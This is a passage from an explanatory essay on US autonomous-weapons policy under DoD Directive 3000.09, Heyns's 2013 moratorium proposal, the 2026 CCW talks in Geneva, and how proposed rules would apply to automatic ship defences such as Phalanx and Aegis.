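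The directive covered human-supervised weapons by name and exempted some of them only from the senior review, but early summaries misdescribed it. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones*, a 2013 article, placed Patriot outside the directive because the system required human supervision. *New US policy*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, overstated the directive's restrictions, describing it as requiring a human always to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force.

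### Why no human in the loop?

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that "commanders and operators" can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgement without approving each shot. For example, a captain exercises judgement over force by studying the traffic around the ship, activating a rule for fast, low contacts and switching it off an hour later, even if the computer fires during that hour.

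The permission for supervised defences confirms this reading, because a requirement for a human in the loop would have outlawed the automatic mode of the Phalanx. The Pentagon also allowed weapons without a supervisor if senior officials approved them.

The directive was closer to a licensing scheme than to the "form of moratorium" that Heyns welcomed. Three officials could approve a weapon, and the deputy secretary of defense could waive everything in the senior review except the legal check "in cases of urgent military operational need".

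As far as the public record shows, nobody had used this scheme. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the later update, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process.

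This might mean that the armed forces proposed no weapon that needed review, or that they fitted their proposals into the exempt classes. The Pentagon used the term "semi-autonomous" for LRASM, the anti-ship missile that picked one ship out of three in a test. Just Security reported in July 2026 that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use.

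### Revisions since 2012

The department had to renew the original directive within five years or it would expire in November 2022. The department updated it in 2017 with few changes to its wording, then replaced it with a new version that took effect on 25 January 2023. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the new version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

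Human Rights Watch agreed that the change was small and criticized it for that reason. The department had kept the clause on human judgement and the waiver, which was now for "urgent military need". AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an unofficial copy of the new text, includes the clause on human judgement.

The 2012 exemption covered the defence of crewed platforms, so a supervised gun on an uncrewed vessel would have needed senior review. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended the exemption to supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels from attack by objects. Letting a computer fire was originally justified partly because people aboard would die if it fired too late. That reason does not apply to an uncrewed ship, though its owner may still want to protect the ship.

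On 5 June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon, in memorandum NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that this put the policy on a fixed schedule for the first time. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Pentagon head Pete Hegseth about the risk that a rapid rewrite posed to American and allied troops. He asked what would protect them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

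The deadline was in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

Congress meanwhile considered turning part of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate's armed services committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that stressed human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

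Incident reports would help because navies rarely publish what their automatic modes do. But NOTUS found that the bill did not spell out what human judgement would involve. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who was behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". A directive that lets a computer fire at aircraft while a supervisor watches doesn't obviously meet that standard.

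### Heyns's moratorium and the replies

Heyns asked each state to suspend at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until countries agreed on a framework. He did not list research, although he had said elsewhere that arms treaties can restrict it. Under the suspension, a laboratory could have kept writing targeting software, but nobody could have tested it in a weapon.

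The main argument was that people know too little about a weapon's dangers to write good rules before engineers develop it, but once it exists, companies and armed forces have invested in it and resist rules. Heyns thought 2013 offered an unusual chance to stop between those two points, and argued that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wanted to deploy the weapons. Heyns also expected the weapons to make war easier to start, because the side that owned them would lose fewer soldiers. Even if each war then killed fewer people, more wars could mean more deaths overall.

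Heyns also presented the arguments for autonomous weapons. Robots would not kill out of fear, anger or revenge, and they could record everything they did. A robot that was unsure whether a stranger was armed could move closer and fire only if fired upon, while a soldier might shoot in self-defence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a robot within the law of war. If such a machine did better than soldiers, there might be a duty to use it.

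Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, had already replied to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, arguing that critics confused a weapon that is unlawful in itself with an unlawful use of a weapon. A machine that cannot tell civilians from soldiers would be illegal to use in a town, but a commander could lawfully use it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from shipping routes. This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon must break the law, although a weapon bought for the desert could also be used in a town. It is a weaker answer to Heyns, who already accepted that a machine might comply with the law in some settings and also objected on moral grounds.

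In their 2012 essay *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that weapons become autonomous in small steps, so a ban would have no obvious point at which to apply. They also argued that a ban might block technology that spares civilians. They wanted the United States to develop standards early and persuade others to follow them. Heyns, citing them, conceded that robot development is incremental and "bright lines are difficult to find".

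The ship defences partly support Anderson and Waxman. The Phalanx, Aegis and the Harpy had all come into service, and at no point had everyone agreed that machines had begun to choose targets. But the Pentagon drew a fairly clear line in 2012 when it barred supervised defences from selecting people as targets. Although gradual technical change makes it hard to say when a machine became autonomous, it is much easier to tell whether a gun is set to fire at people.

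Heyns proposed a moratorium on deploying weapons that select and attack targets. Read literally, that definition would have covered the Harpy and perhaps the Phalanx, which more than 20 navies had on their ships. Heyns probably did not intend this, because he had listed both as precursors. But a government that wanted to support the moratorium would still have had to ask whether its frigates could keep their guns in automatic mode.

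Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council at the end of May 2013. Pakistan called for a ban. Britain opposed both a ban and a moratorium and argued that existing law was enough. The United States said there were important legal, policy and ethical issues that needed more discussion. Several governments preferred to take the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and they agreed to do so that November. Disarmament diplomats and military experts took over the question, and they worked by consensus, so any state could block a decision.

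### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In November 2026, the parties to that treaty met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating rules. The treaty has 128 parties, according to the legal news site Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

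*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand.

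At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, an expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide only when the drafting ends whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

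Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but the account of the last night names only Russia as refusing the word "negotiate". Jurist's report makes the American part clearer: the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covered autonomous weapons. The Swiss hosts called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss can point to a drafting task with an end date, but the same two countries can still block a protocol in 2028, so the mandate is worth little unless one or both change position.

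The dispute on the last night was about legal force, and it left the drafters with the old problem of how to define autonomous weapons. The UN guidance that Jurist cites describes them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This wording is nearly the same as Heyns's from 2013, and it still fits a Phalanx in automatic mode.

### Where this leaves ship defences

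The mandate does not specify the instrument's contents, so it neither restricts nor protects automatic guns on ships. Stop Killer Robots objected that the outcome would delay proposed prohibitions on autonomous weapons aimed at people, according to Jurist. Such a prohibition alone would not apply to a gun that shoots at missiles.

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that attack people and any autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow others only against targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and within a limited area, and with a supervisor able to intervene and switch the weapon off.

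A Phalanx firing at missiles could meet most of these conditions. Its targets are military, it opens fire within a few kilometres, and it has an override. However, a supervisor with eight seconds to use the override may not count as able to intervene. Aegis in Auto-Special could meet the conditions if the captain kept the rule narrow and active only briefly. The original Harpy would probably fail because nobody can call it back.

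Neither approach settles what to do about piloted aircraft. If a treaty treats a jet as an object, a ship's computer may still fire at it under human supervision, as the Pentagon's policy appears to allow. If the treaty treats firing at the jet as an attack on its pilot, navies would have to exclude aircraft from their guns' automatic modes or have a person approve each shot.
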